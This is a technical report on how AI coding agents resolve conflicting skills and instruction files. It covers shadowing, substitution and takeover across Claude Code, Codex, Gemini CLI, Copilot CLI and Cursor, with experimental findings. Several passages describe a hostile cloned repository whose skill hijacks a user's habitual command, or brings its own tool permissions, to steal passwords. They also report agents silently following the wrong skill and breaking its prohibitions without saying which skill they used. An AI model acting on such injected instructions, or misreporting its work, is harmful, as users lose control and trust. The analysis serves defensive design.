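# Conflicts between instruction packages in AI agents: which one wins, and whether the user is told

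## How instructions reach an agent and how they can collide

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it open files, run commands and send requests to other services. Its behaviour depends partly on packages of written instructions, which people install much as they install programs. These packages can come from the vendor, an employer, a code repository, the user's own folders or a public registry. Two packages can share a name, do the same job or give opposite instructions. The software or the model then determines which one applies, and the user often never learns of the conflict.

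### The parts of an agent

The model takes in text and produces text. According to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the open-model host Hugging Face, a model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. It can output a request for an action, but other software has to perform it. That software, the harness, calls the model, carries out the actions, returns the results and controls when the loop stops. Some engineers use "harness" only for this loop and call the model's instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding". Others use "harness" for everything except the model. The wider sense suits this report better because the program that runs the loop also finds and arranges the instructions. Anthropic's *Glossary* for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude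 as the model inside it.

A model's context window holds everything the model can take into account at a given moment. Its size is limited and is measured in tokens (short pieces of words). The system prompt is the text that the vendor puts at the start of the window, before the user's first message. A tool is an action, such as reading a file, that the harness can carry out when the model calls it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. An MCP server is a program that uses this standard to offer an agent extra tools, such as one that searches a company's Slack messages.

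This report uses "instruction package" for any installable unit of written instructions, whether a skill, an instruction file or a plugin's skills. A skill is a folder with a file named SKILL.md, which contains instructions for when and how to do one kind of task. An instruction file holds standing instructions for a whole project or user, such as build commands, conventions and prohibitions. Claude Code's instruction file is named CLAUDE.md. More than 60,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md, an open plain-text format for the same purpose with no required fields. A plugin can bundle several skills with MCP servers and other extensions, so that a user installs them all at once.

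Each package also has a scope, the place where someone installed it. An administrator can deploy a skill to every machine in an organisation, and a developer can keep personal skills that load in all of her projects. A team can commit skills to a repository for everyone who works there, and a plugin can include its own skills. As a result, an agent can have two packages for the same task even though nobody chose to combine them.

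### The life of a skill

A developer might have a personal skill for committing code (recording a set of changes in the project's history), while her team keeps another skill for the same task in the repository.

| | Personal `commit` skill | Project `commit` skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description | Commits the current changes. Use when the user asks to commit. | Commits changes in this repository. Use when the user asks to commit. |
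| Rules in the body | Stage every changed file. Write a one-line message. Push to the shared server afterwards. | Run the tests first. Begin the message with the ticket number. Never push. |

The skills conflict on pushing, but their instructions on the ticket number and the tests are compatible. An agent could follow both sets by running the tests and writing a one-line message that begins with a ticket number.

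When a session starts, the harness looks for skills. In their guide for agent developers, the maintainers of Agent Skills, the open standard for the format, recommend scanning at least the project's folders and the user's own, and treating any subfolder with a file named exactly SKILL.md as a skill. The harness reads the skill's name and description from a block of metadata at the top of the file, then stores a record of the skill. The maintainers suggest storing these records in an in-memory table keyed by name. Such a table holds only one record per name, so two skills called `commit` collide before the model has received any text from either. Discovery can also continue later in the session. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, Claude Code picks up skills from a subdirectory the first time the model reads or edits a file there.

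Next, the harness gives the model a catalog of the names and descriptions of the skills it found, without their full instructions. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also includes the path of each file, according to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*. Harnesses use a catalog because each entry takes up only roughly 50 to 100 tokens, so an agent with twenty skills does not have to load all twenty sets of instructions for a conversation that needs one.

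Claude Code can shrink the catalog further. It cuts each entry at 1,536 characters and limits the whole list to 1% of the context window. If the list is too long, it keeps every name but drops descriptions, starting with those of the skills the user invokes least. *One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of conflicts between skills in Claude Code, measured what the model would see with two similar skills in a project. For one model, Opus 5, the limit was 6,000 characters, shared with the skills that ship with Claude Code. At least one of the two descriptions would have disappeared in 95.8% of the Opus 5 sessions. The researchers raised the limit to 20,000 characters for their experiments. If a user has not raised it, the model may have to choose between a skill with a description and one with only a name.

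A user can activate a skill by typing its name, as in `/commit`, and the harness looks it up and supplies the text. The model can also open a skill itself when it judges from the catalog that the skill fits the request. Most harnesses leave that judgement to the model and do no keyword matching. In its prompt for the command-line version of Codex (quoted in a blog post by Willison, 2025), OpenAI tells the model to treat the description as "the primary trigger signal" and to ask a brief question if unsure. A skill's author can use a metadata setting to prevent the model from opening it on its own, which Anthropic recommends for skills with side effects, such as `/commit`. Neither author in the invented case has used this setting.

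The body enters the context only at this point. In Claude Code it arrives as a single message and stays there for later turns, and the harness does not read the file again. If the conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary and carries over only the first 5,000 tokens of each recently used skill, up to a total of 25,000, so a long session can lose rules that the model had been following. A body may also point to other files, such as scripts or reference documents, which the model opens when a step requires them. The maintainers of the format use the term "progressive disclosure" for this three-stage loading of the name and description at the start, the body on activation, and supporting files on demand. The term refers to disclosure to the model, not to the user.

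The model therefore chooses a skill before reading its rules. As Yan and colleagues point out, it chooses between two similar skills based on a few hundred characters each, while the requirements are usually in the body. The developer's two descriptions are almost identical, and neither includes "Never push". An author could move the most important rule into the description, for which the standard allows 1,024 characters, but the description is meant to tell the model when a skill applies, and few authors will think to put a prohibition there.

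### Instruction files load together

Instruction files, by contrast, are loaded in full before the user asks for anything. Claude Code collects the CLAUDE.md files from the working directory and every directory above it, along with the user's own and the organisation's, and joins them into one text. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex similarly reads a global file and then the project's files, and combines them into one prompt before any work begins. Files deeper in the project can be loaded later. Claude Code loads those in a subdirectory when the model first accesses another file there.

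Instruction files are loaded without anyone having to select them, so a poor description can't keep one out of the prompt. As a result, the model sees both sides of any contradiction between them. Anthropic warns users that if two instructions contradict each other, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily", and says that these files are treated as context and not enforced. The maintainers of AGENTS.md give a rule that the file closest to the edited code wins and the user's explicit request overrides every file. But where a harness joins the files into one text, the overridden instruction is still in the prompt, so the rule holds only to the extent that the model follows it.

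In a few exceptions, one file replaces another. In Codex, AGENTS.override.md replaces the AGENTS.md beside it. By default, Claude Code reads a repository's AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the working directory or above. A developer who adds a private CLAUDE.local.md to a repository that has only an AGENTS.md therefore switches off the team's file for herself, perhaps without meaning to.

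For most extensions, the type determines whether they combine or replace one another. According to Anthropic, Claude Code combines instruction files and leaves the model to reconcile them, but when two skills or two MCP servers have the same name, it uses only one definition. Plugin skills avoid this conflict because the harness adds the plugin's name to the front of each skill's name.

### Three kinds of collision

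The two `commit` skills can collide in three ways, and a small change in the set-up can turn one kind of collision into another.

In the example, both skills are called `commit`, so a harness that keeps only one skill per name has to drop one of them. It chooses by a fixed rule, and platforms differ on whether the personal or the project copy wins. Claude Code keeps the personal copy. When the developer asks for a commit, the agent therefore pushes her half-finished work to the shared server, which her team forbade. The model has not disobeyed the team's rule, because the harness never passed it on. Hiding one package because another has the same name is called shadowing. A harness that lists both copies, as Codex does, leaves the choice to the model.

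**Same job, different names.** Suppose the team renames its skill `team-commit`. The names no longer clash, so the harness lists both skills. When the developer asks for a commit, both descriptions fit and the model picks one. If she is relying on the team's rules and the model opens her personal skill, the result is substitution, in which a different package does the job in place of the one installed for it. Comparing the names would not reveal this risk. Yan and colleagues estimate that nearly one in four installed skills sits beside another that does the same job.

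**Contradictory rules in one context.** The model can also end up with the text of both skills in its context. Suppose the developer types `/team-commit` in the morning, and in the afternoon the model opens `commit` on its own. The morning's text is still in the conversation, so the model now has both "never push" and "push afterwards". The developer could also load both skills at once, since Claude Code lets a user at the terminal stack up to six in a single message. If the team had put its rules in CLAUDE.md instead, they would have been present from the start, and any use of the personal skill would have introduced the contradiction. In each case, the model decides whether to push as it works. It may also follow only the personal skill and leave out the ticket number, even though the two skills don't conflict on that point. This is takeover, in which the model follows one package and drops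 even the compatible rules of the other.

A collision is silent if it changes the outcome and the user finds no notice of it in the interface or in the agent's reply. It can be silent even if the precedence rule is published, because the rule describes what happens in general, not what happened in the user's session. The maintainers of Agent Skills advise developers to log a warning when two names clash "so the user knows a skill was shadowed", but a warning in a debug log works only if the user sees the log.

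The developer is likely to miss the substitution because both skills produce what she asked for, a commit with a sensible message, and nothing in the commit shows that the tests weren't run. Yan and colleagues cite a worse case from a public issue report. A developer asked for a project's "self-improvement" skill, but a personal copy with the same name ran instead and targeted an unrelated repository. The developer noticed only after reading the output.

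### The contrast with package managers

Package managers, the programs that install and update software libraries, catch many incompatibilities early because package authors declare what their packages need. Suppose one Python package requires version 2 or later of a library and another requires a version below 2. Python's installer, pip, compares the two ranges, finds no version in both, and stops with an error. It does this without running either package or analyzing what the packages do.

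A skill gives an installer very little to compare. Agent Skills' *Specification* allows six metadata fields: name, description, licence, compatibility, a free-form "metadata" field and a list of pre-approved tools. None lets an author declare that a skill depends on or conflicts with another. The compatibility field is free text about the environment, such as a need for git or internet access. An author may write a version number in the free-form field, but Claude Code does not act on that field's contents. The standard's validation tool checks whether a single skill's metadata is well formed. A simple program can compare names to find the first of the three kinds of collision before anything runs, but it would have to interpret prose to find the other two.

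Two libraries with compatible version numbers can still break each other when they run, and package managers don't guarantee otherwise. But libraries declare a large share of what can conflict, while skills leave almost all of it undeclared.

Even a program that understood both skills perfectly could not always tell at installation whether they conflict, because that can depend, as Yan and colleagues observe, on a request the user has not yet made. If the developer writes "commit this", the agent pushes under one skill but not the other. If she writes "commit this, but don't push yet", an agent that obeys her won't push under either skill, and the two differ only in the tests, the staging and the form of the commit message.

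## Shadowing: two packages with the same name

A shadowed package is missing from both the model's catalog and the user's menu because the harness kept another package with the same name. A user can check for shadowing by deleting the package that runs and starting a new session. If the other package then appears under that name, the deleted one was shadowing it. By contrast, a skill the user has switched off in her settings stays missing whatever else she deletes.

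Harnesses differ on what counts as the same name. The Agent Skills maintainers suggest looking skills up by the name in their metadata, whereas Anthropic says Claude Code compares folder names. If two Claude Code skills have different folder names but the same metadata name, one gets that name as its command and the user can still call the other by its folder name. Two links to the same folder don't collide either, because Claude Code loads the skill only once.

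Authors tend to name a skill after the job the skill does, so two skills can easily end up with the same name. In experiments on Claude Code, Yan and colleagues used 228 pairs of skills that did the same job but came from different authors. In 81 pairs, both skills had the same name. That share is probably higher than a user would encounter by chance, because the researchers searched for similar skills partly by name.

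Shadowing removes much more than an ordinary override does. Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the terminal, does both. It applies settings from the user, then the repository, then a local file, and resolves most of them one key at a time. If a repository sets a merge strategy, it replaces the developer's merge strategy but leaves her choice of model alone. Hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at fixed moments, run from both the user and the repository. But when two skills have the same name, Copilot CLI uses the project's copy and ignores the entire personal copy, including its scripts, reference files and any rules that the project's copy doesn't mention.

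The missing prohibitions are the most worrying part. Someone may notice a missing step from the gap it leaves in the result, but an agent without the instruction "never change the database" can change the database while following all its remaining instructions.

### The same `deploy` skill on five platforms

Suppose a company has four skills called `deploy`, all of which put a web application online.

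| Scope | Author | Distinctive rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisation | Security team | Get an approval number. Never deploy on a Friday. |
| Personal | One developer | Upload straight to the live site. |
| Project | Her team | Run the tests. Deploy to a staging server first. Never change the database. |
| Plugin `cloudhost` | A hosting company | Build the application and upload it to the company's servers. |

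In its documentation of 24 November 2026, Anthropic ranks the organisation's skills above personal ones, and personal ones above the project's. So when the developer types `/deploy`, Claude Code runs the security team's skill and hides her own and her team's. On a computer without the organisation's copy, her own skill would run and her team's would stay hidden. The plugin's copy is still available as `/cloudhost:deploy`.

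For several other clashes, Anthropic uses longer names instead of shadowing. If a repository has one `deploy` at its root and another in the subfolder `apps/web`, Claude Code keeps both. `/deploy` runs the root copy, but Claude Code also lists the subfolder's copy for the model, with an instruction to invoke whichever copy belongs to the files it is working on. Since version 2.1.309, a clashing skill from a directory outside the project gets that directory's name as a prefix, as in `/cli:deploy`. Since version 2.1.269, a clashing skill synced from the user's online account loses only its short name and still runs as `/anthropic-skills:deploy`. Among skills that people write themselves, shadowing now happens mainly between the organisation, personal and project scopes.

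Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, would run the team's skill. Google's *Managing Agent Skills* ranks four sources from lowest to highest precedence: skills built into the program, skills from extensions (Google's counterpart to plugins), the user's own skills, and those in the current workspace. There is no level for an organisation, so the security team could only distribute its `deploy` as an extension or copy it into every user's folder, and the project's copy would override it either way.

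Copilot CLI also uses the project's skill over the personal one, and it silently ignores a plugin's skill if a project or personal skill has the same name. GitLab, a code-hosting company, gives project skills priority in its agent so that a team can replace a user's general skill with a version for the project.

OpenAI's Codex reads skills from repository, user, administrator and system locations. If two skills have the same name, neither overrides the other and Codex does not merge them, so both can appear in the list the user selects from. The developer could find three entries called `deploy` there.

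The evidence for Cursor, an AI code editor, consists of bug reports on the company's forum that describe opposite failures. *Critical Issue* (2026) reports that a January build loaded one skill, `planning-with-files`, from 11 paths. Ten were in Codex folders and one was in Claude Code's plugin cache, and the versions ranged from 2.3.0 to 2.10.0. *Workspace Skill Resolution Issue with Identical Skill Names* (2026) reports that when a user with a May build opened two repositories in one workspace, each with a skill of the same name, neither skill appeared in the command menu. A reply in each thread confirmed the bug. The reply to the second report suggested giving the folders different names and agreed that Cursor should show both skills or let the user pick one. Cursor may have fixed either problem since.

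| Platform | Copy that `deploy` reaches | Copies hidden | Date of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Organisation's | Personal and project | 24 November 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | Project's | Personal and extension | 3 October 2026 |
| Copilot CLI | Project's | Personal and plugin | 3 October 2026 |
| Codex | No single winner | None | 3 October 2026 |
| Cursor | Varies between reports | None in one report, both in the other | Builds of January and May 2026 |

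The October dates are when Yan and colleagues consulted the vendors' pages. They recorded the same results for conflicts between personal and project skills.

Project-first precedence is common but not universal, since Claude Code does the reverse and Codex doesn't choose at all. Agent Skills' maintainers nevertheless describe it as "the universal convention across existing implementations". On a team that uses more than one agent, two colleagues with the same personal skill and the same repository can type the same command and get different procedures because one works in Claude Code and the other in Gemini CLI.

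Besides the logged warning, the maintainers ask each harness to apply a fixed rule, which is easier to satisfy. Within a single scope, the harness can use either the first or the last copy it finds, as long as it is consistent. This applies, for instance, when a project has a `deploy` skill in two different skills folders. A fixed rule at least lets a careful user work out in advance which skill will run.

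None of the documented rankings depends on which copy is newer, so a personal copy that the developer made a year ago can keep hiding a project skill that her team updated yesterday. The user with 11 copies of `planning-with-files` asked Cursor to let the latest version win, but the skill format doesn't require a version field.

### The case for the project's copy

The argument for project-first assumes that a more specific instruction should override a more general one, because its author knew more about the situation, and that a team needs its repository to behave the same way for every user.

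An incident with the "self-improvement" skill supports the premise about teams. A personal fork (a copy that someone has since changed) targeted an unrelated repository. On 11 September 2026 a developer opened an issue about it in the public repository seasoned-skills, whose title warned that a personal skill could silently shadow the project's generated skills. A project-first rule would have prevented the mix-up. One report can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that the wrong copy can act on the wrong repository, which is a more serious error than a badly formatted commit message.

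Yan and colleagues reproduced the set-up in a controlled experiment. For each of their 81 same-name pairs, they put one skill in the project and the other in the personal folder, then gave three Claude models a task meant for the project's skill. Claude Code left the project's skill out of the catalog in all 243 runs. The models sometimes opened its files anyway, but the share of runs that used it was 35 percentage points lower than when it was the only one of the two installed. The models also met fewer of the project skill's distinctive requirements, by 3.9 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.5).

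In some runs the loss was complete, which the average does not show. In one, Opus 5 finished the task under the personal skill, met none of the project skill's three main requirements, and named no skill in its reply. The researchers conclude that a team using Claude Code "cannot guarantee that its members run its version" of a skill. But they scored every run as if the user wanted the project's skill. A user who wanted her personal skill would also lose something if the project skill took precedence, and the experiment did not measure how much. It therefore shows that shadowing does harm, but not which order does less.

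The premise about specificity is weaker than it looks, because a personal skill is specific too, but to a person rather than a place. GitHub's settings allow for both kinds of specificity. A developer can keep a local file with her own preferences for one repository, and that file overrides the repository's shared settings. Copilot CLI's ranking for skills has no matching level. If she puts her own variant of her team's `deploy` for this repository in her personal folder under the same name, the team's copy hides it, even though a ranking based on specificity should favor her variant.

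Specificity is also no evidence that a skill's author can be trusted. Suppose the developer clones an unfamiliar open-source project that contains a `deploy` skill. The skill's author knows the project better than she does, but may also be trying to steal her passwords. Under project-first, the command she uses every day now runs that stranger's instructions, and any precautions in her own skill no longer apply.

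### Cloned repositories and the user's own copy

The argument for personal-first starts from this case. A freshly cloned repository is untrusted, the user chose her personal skills herself, and a command she types from habit should mean the same thing in every folder. If all of that holds, a repository should not be able to replace her skill. Agent Skills' maintainers recommend project-first, but in the same guide they warn that a freshly cloned repository could silently inject instructions into the agent's context.

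The September incident shows the problem with relying on the user's choice. The fork was in the developer's own folder, and nothing in the account suggests that the project was hostile, yet the wrong skill ran. Someone who installs a skill for one repository hasn't necessarily chosen it for every repository that uses the same name. People also forget what they have installed. A personal folder can fill up over months with copies, experiments and forks, and personal-first gives all of them priority over whatever a team has agreed on.

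Personal-first also offers little protection against a hostile repository, since it covers only the names that the user already has. An attacker who calls the skill `release` instead of `deploy` gets it into Claude Code's catalog without displacing anything. A project's skill can also replace Claude Code's own features. One called `code-review` replaces the skill of that name that ships with Claude Code, and in a local terminal session, one called `usage` replaces the built-in `/usage` command.

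Permissions make the exposure worse, because a skill's metadata can list tools that the agent may use without asking. In July 2026 Anthropic stated that such a list in a project's skill took effect only after the user accepted a dialog to trust the folder. By November it stated in its documentation that trust does not affect the list, which applies even when Claude Code runs unattended in a folder the user has never trusted. Anthropic therefore tells users to review these lists before they run Claude Code in a repository. A cloned repository cannot replace the user's personal `deploy`, but every other skill in it can still bring its own permissions.

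A trust check deals with the danger more directly. Agent Skills' maintainers suggest that a harness load a project's skills only after the user has marked the folder as trusted. Until then, the stranger's `deploy` can't take over the developer's command. In Google's Gemini CLI, the agent must instead ask for permission each time it activates a skill. But once the developer trusts a folder, a `deploy` skill that someone adds to it later will take over her command, and a permission prompt helps her only if it identifies which `deploy` she is approving.

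Even so, project-first with a trust check seems a better default than personal-first. It handles both the untrusted clone and the forgotten fork, whereas personal-first handles the fork badly and the clone only in part. The remaining drawback is that people who deliberately want their own variant of a team's skill have to give it another name.

### Company policy

A company is responsible for what its agents do on its machines, and its policy has little force if anyone can remove it by creating a folder with the right name. So it seems the organisation's skill should win, as it does in Claude Code.

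In the `deploy` example, the security team wrote two rules for the whole company, and the project team wrote three for an application that it knows well, including the ban on changing the database. The agent could follow all five rules by getting an approval number, waiting until Monday, running the tests, using the staging server and leaving the database alone. But Claude Code drops the project's skill, so the agent follows the Friday rule and has no instruction about the database. The security team may never learn that its policy displaced a safety rule, because it can't read every skill in every repository before choosing a name.

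The winning skill also replaces only skills that share its name. If a developer has a skill called `ship` that does the same job, the model can open that one instead, and neither the approval number nor the Friday rule enters the context. Even when the organisation's `deploy` loads, the model may fail to follow it. Anthropic advises users to move a rule that must hold every time into a hook, which runs whether or not the model is following a skill. Administrators can also block particular tools through permission rules. If the Friday rule is meant as a policy, a hook that blocks Friday deployments would enforce it whichever skill the model opens, and the project's `deploy` could keep the rest of its instructions.

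According to GitHub, a Copilot CLI administrator can pin a plugin so that users can't disable it on their own machines. The program's plugin screen marks it as managed and blocks the change. But a project or personal skill still hides a plugin's skill of the same name, so if an administrator ships the company's `deploy` in a pinned plugin, the plugin stays enabled but its `deploy` may never run. Organisation-first would fix this for that one name, so the argument for it is somewhat convincing where a company wants a single standard procedure, but much less so where it wants to impose one or two rules on procedures that differ from team to team.

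### Prefixes and their limits

Each of these rankings determines whose rule should prevail when two skills contradict each other, but none gives a reason to discard rules that don't conflict. A harness could avoid losing those rules by keeping both packages under distinct names, as Claude Code does with its plugin prefixes. The developer can then type `/cloudhost:deploy` for the hosting company's procedure and `/deploy` for the other one.

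In July 2026 Anthropic's documentation stated that, because of these prefixes, plugin skills "cannot conflict with other levels". The prefixes do prevent name conflicts, but the model's catalog still contains two descriptions of the same job. If the developer writes "put this online" without naming a skill, the model has to choose between them.

Yan and colleagues tested this with the same 81 pairs. They put one skill in the project and the other in a plugin, so the catalog held both, and again set tasks meant for the project's skill. The models used the project's skill in 58% of runs and the plugin's in 2.9%. Adding the plugin lowered use of the project's skill by 6.2 percentage points compared with having that skill alone. When the researchers instead put both skills in the project and added "-2" to the name of the second, the drop was 16.9 points.

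This result suits a team that wants its own skill to run, but not a developer who installed the plugin for its `deploy`, because the model will hardly ever open that skill unless she types its full name. The experiment doesn't show why the models avoided plugin skills. The prefix may have made them look less relevant, or their place in the catalog may have mattered, because Claude Code groups skills by source. In either case, the prefix replaced a fixed rule with a strong tendency, which is harder for a user to look up.

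Claude Code's rule for subfolders helps the model more, because the harness provides an instruction for choosing between the skills as well as a longer name. If the task concerns files in `apps/web`, the model is told to use the `deploy` from `apps/web`. This works because a subfolder's skill is tied to one part of the project. Plugins and personal skills are not, so a similar instruction would be hard to write for them.

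Precedence matters again with short names. If the `cloudhost` plugin's author has set the skill's name to `deploy` in its metadata, `/deploy` also runs the plugin's skill as long as no other command uses that name. The developer may get used to the short form. When her team later adds a `deploy` skill to the repository, `/deploy` starts running the team's skill instead. To her, this looks much like shadowing, though it doesn't meet the definition above because both skills are still installed and reachable.

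Prefixes can also collide. If a user adds two outside directories that are both called `cli`, Claude Code extends the second prefix with the name of the parent folder, as in `/b/cli:verify`. Measures like these protect against accidental collisions but do less against someone who deliberately picks a misleading plugin name. Guarding against that calls for reserved names and checks for look-alike characters.

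Codex keeps every copy under the same name, so users have to tell the copies apart by other means, such as the file path. In *How do you handle overlapping Codex skills in larger skill catalogs?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user describes experimenting with an extra step before each task, where the agent groups skills that could do the same job and selects the smallest useful set. The user preferred this to merging everything into one document, because a merged document soon goes out of date.

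Another option is to make replacement explicit. In *Extension override skills*, a proposal for a small software project on GitHub, an extension lists the skills it replaces in a field called `replaces`. In one set-up this reduced the installed skills from 13 to 8. A skill is then removed only when an author asks for it, not when two authors happen to choose the same name. One flaw is that the project's record of installed skills lists only those that remain, so a user who checks it later can't see which ones were replaced. Yan and colleagues propose something similar for agent platforms, where a project could declare which skill must win.

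The Agent Skills format has no such field, so a team that wants its procedure to remain available on every platform has to choose a name nobody else is likely to use. The name `acme-web-deploy` would avoid the clash in all five products. The catalog would then list both that package and the developer's own `deploy`, and the model would decide which to open unless she typed one of the names.

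## Substitution: two packages for the same job

Suppose the developer with both `deploy` and `acme-web-deploy` in her catalog writes "put this online". Substitution occurs if the model opens her own skill when she is relying on the team's procedure.

She may end up with the same wrong procedure as under shadowing, but less predictably. Shadowing follows from a fixed rule in the harness, so it happens in every session, whereas a model can pick one skill today and the other tomorrow. When Yan and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with the same model, skills and request, the repeats agreed in 88.9% of comparisons on whether the model used the installed skill. A developer who checks once that the right skill runs therefore has good evidence, but no guarantee, that it will run the next time.

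Yan and colleagues use "substitution" for a switch made by either the platform or the model. In their main experiment, though, the harness always listed both skills, so those figures measure only the model's choice.

In interference, the model uses the right skill, but the other one still affects the result. For example, the model might open `acme-web-deploy` and then run an upload script that belongs to `deploy`. It may not even have to open the other skill for this to happen. In *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers evaluate skills, Zhang (2026) notes that names and descriptions in the system prompt can change an agent's behaviour even if the agent never invokes the skill. Takeover is narrower, and the experiments in *One Skill Takes Over* (2026) start with both files already in the context, so the model doesn't choose which to open.

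### The checkpoint case and core functions

One project in Yan and colleagues' experiment had a skill called `checkpoint`, which saves a note so that someone else can pick up unfinished work. The skill's author had banned any change to the state of git, the program that records the project's history. With only this skill installed, Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 wrote the note and committed nothing. The researchers then added another author's skill for the same job, under the folder name `checkpoint-2`. Given the same request, Haiku used the new skill, committed the work, and did not mention in its reply which skill it had followed. Both runs produced the note, so a test that only checks whether the agent completed the task would pass both.

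To measure this kind of loss, the researchers needed a list of what each skill adds. They call these items core functions. A requirement counts as one if it meets three conditions:

- Without the skill, even a capable model would probably leave it undone.
- The skill's text contains it word for word.
- Someone can check it in the agent's output, such as its files, commit messages, commands or final reply.

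Prohibitions count, but examples and sample outputs do not. In the deployment example, "deploy to a staging server first" would probably qualify. "Run the tests" might not, because many models would run them without being told.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra extracted the core functions, reading one skill at a time and without seeing any run. It found an average of 8.4 per skill and ranked them, mainly by the strength of their wording, so that a "MUST" or "NEVER" came before a "SHOULD". For each request, the researchers took the three highest-ranked functions that applied and defined a run's fidelity as the share of these it fulfilled. Because they fixed all this before the experiment, they could not pick the requirements that happened to fail.

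A core function is exclusive if the other skill does not specify the same behaviour. For example, only `checkpoint` bans touching git. If both skills had banned it, the switch would have done no harm on that point. Among the pairs in the experiment, 73% of the installed skill's applicable core functions were exclusive, so two skills for the same job usually share rather few core functions.

### How often two such skills meet

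Yan and colleagues took snapshots of 20,947 public repositories and worked out which skills Claude Code would load together in each. They matched each installed skill with others that had similar descriptions, which produced 822,109 candidate pairs. GPT-6 Astra then read a random sample of 3,754 pairs and judged that in 1,639 of them the two skills did the same job.

From this sample they estimate that 23.5% of installed skills (95% confidence interval 21.2% to 25.7%) already share an installation with another skill for the same job. For 63.7%, another author has published or installed such a skill elsewhere, so a conflict could arise if a user added it.

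Some of these pairs look deliberate, such as `qa-patrol` and its variant `qa-patrol-team`. Others probably appeared when someone copied a whole collection of skills into a project. One project has both Anthropic's and OpenAI's skill for Word documents. In the 489 projects that had copied a whole collection, 37% of the skills examined did the same job as another skill in the project, compared with 19% in other projects.

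Both estimates are probably too low. The judging model compared each skill only with its most similar candidate, and public repositories rarely show the personal skills and plugins that their developers have added. The estimates also depend on a judgement about what counts as the same job. Two human raters checked 100 of the model's verdicts, and their consensus agreed with the model at 0.72 on a scale where researchers usually want at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. "Nearly one in four" is therefore a reasonable estimate, but "the same job" has no exact boundary.

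Similar wording is a poor guide to whether two skills compete. Among pairs from different projects that scored below 0.9 for similarity, where 1 means identical descriptions, fewer than four in ten did the same job. Some pairs with quite different descriptions did the same job.

In about 60% of the pairs that could conflict, the installed skill was what the researchers call normative, meaning it contained conventions or safety rules for work that a capable model could finish without it. In about a third, it was a capability skill, which supplies knowledge or tools that the model lacks. In the remaining 9% or so, it came with scripts.

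### What a rival skill changes

The researchers chose 312 pairs of skills. In each pair, one was the installed skill, which they assumed the user wanted, and the other was its rival. They wrote a request for the installed skill's job and a small starting repository. The request gave the facts a developer would mention but never named a skill or used phrases from its description. They ran each pair with the installed skill alone, the rival alone, both together, and the installed skill beside an unrelated one. Further set-ups changed the listing order and the rival's location. Three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5) did every task, and the study totalled 6,368 runs, including repeats and a later test.

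Adding the rival had these effects, compared with having the installed skill alone:

| Measure | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that use the installed skill | −19.9 | −23.1 to −16.7 |
| Its first three core functions fulfilled | −2.6 | −4.4 to −0.8 |
| Its exclusive core functions fulfilled | −5.6 | −7.3 to −3.8 |
| Core functions shared with the rival fulfilled | +0.1 | −2.8 to +2.9 |
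| Tasks completed | +1.9 | −1.0 to +4.9 |

The agents used the installed skill in about 50% of runs, down from about 70%. They completed as many tasks as before and did worse only on requirements specific to the installed skill.

To test whether a longer catalog alone could cause this, the researchers included an unrelated skill. Adding it lowered use of the installed skill by 5.9 points but barely changed fidelity (−0.2 points), and agents used the unrelated skill instead in only 0.1% of runs. Installing one more skill is therefore nearly harmless if it does a different job.

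The pairs that real projects had already combined gave almost the same result as the pairs the researchers put together, with an 18.3-point drop in use. A smaller check on OpenAI's Codex, using three of OpenAI's models, also gave similar results. On 193 pairs, the rival lowered use of the installed skill by 18.2 points, compared with 20.1 on Claude Code for the same pairs. Fidelity on the first three exclusive core functions fell by 3.4 points, compared with 4.6 on Claude Code, and task completion again did not drop. This is good evidence that the main effect isn't specific to one vendor's models or harness, though the researchers ran the rest of the design only on Claude Code.

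### How large the loss is

Fidelity fell by only 2.6 points while use fell by 20, partly because fidelity had little room to fall. With the installed skill alone, the models fulfilled 57.3% of its first three core functions. With only the rival installed, they still fulfilled 46.3% of them, because the rival's instructions covered some of the same functions and the models performed others unprompted. Even if the rival had displaced the installed skill in every run, the expected loss would have been about 11 points.

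Even with no competing skill present, the models met only 57.3% of the most strongly worded requirements that applied. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in a benchmark of 79 real skills and 177 tasks. Even in runs where the agent had opened the right skill, no combination of model and harness averaged more than 0.638 out of 1 for following the prescribed steps. When an agent breaks a rule, the cause is more often a failure to open or follow the skill than interference from another skill, so a user can't assume that the two skills conflicted.

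The average can still mislead an individual user, because most runs lost nothing and a few lost a lot. Runs that opened the rival first lost 37% of the exclusive core functions that the same model had fulfilled with the installed skill alone, and 8% of the shared ones. For someone who installed a skill for one prohibition, as with `checkpoint`, that 37% matters much more than the mean over 312 pairs.

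It is also less clear than the headline suggests how much of the loss is substitution. With both skills installed, the models used only the rival in 12.1% of runs and neither skill in 38.0%. Yan and colleagues divided the total loss of fidelity between the groups:

| Skills the run used | Share of runs | Share of the fidelity loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the rival | 12.1% | 36% |
| Neither | 38.0% | 45% |
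| The installed skill, alone or with the rival | 49.9% | 20% |

Substituted runs lost the most, at 8.0 points each. Runs that used the installed skill lost about one point each, so interference seems to be a minor problem here. But the largest share of the total loss came from runs that used no skill. This is odd, because the unrelated skill produced almost as many such runs (36.0%) without lowering fidelity.

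Zhang's review suggests caution about reading causes into this split. The agent decides during the run whether to open a skill, so the groups may differ in other ways, such as how hard their tasks were. The shares show where the loss occurred, but not what would happen if one group disappeared. Comparing the rival with the unrelated skill is safer because the researchers controlled which one was present. This comparison supports their conclusion that a rival mainly adds substitution, on top of the smaller effect of having any second skill. In a later test, they recovered most of the loss by blocking the model's first attempt to open the rival, which is hard to explain if the choice of skill made no difference.

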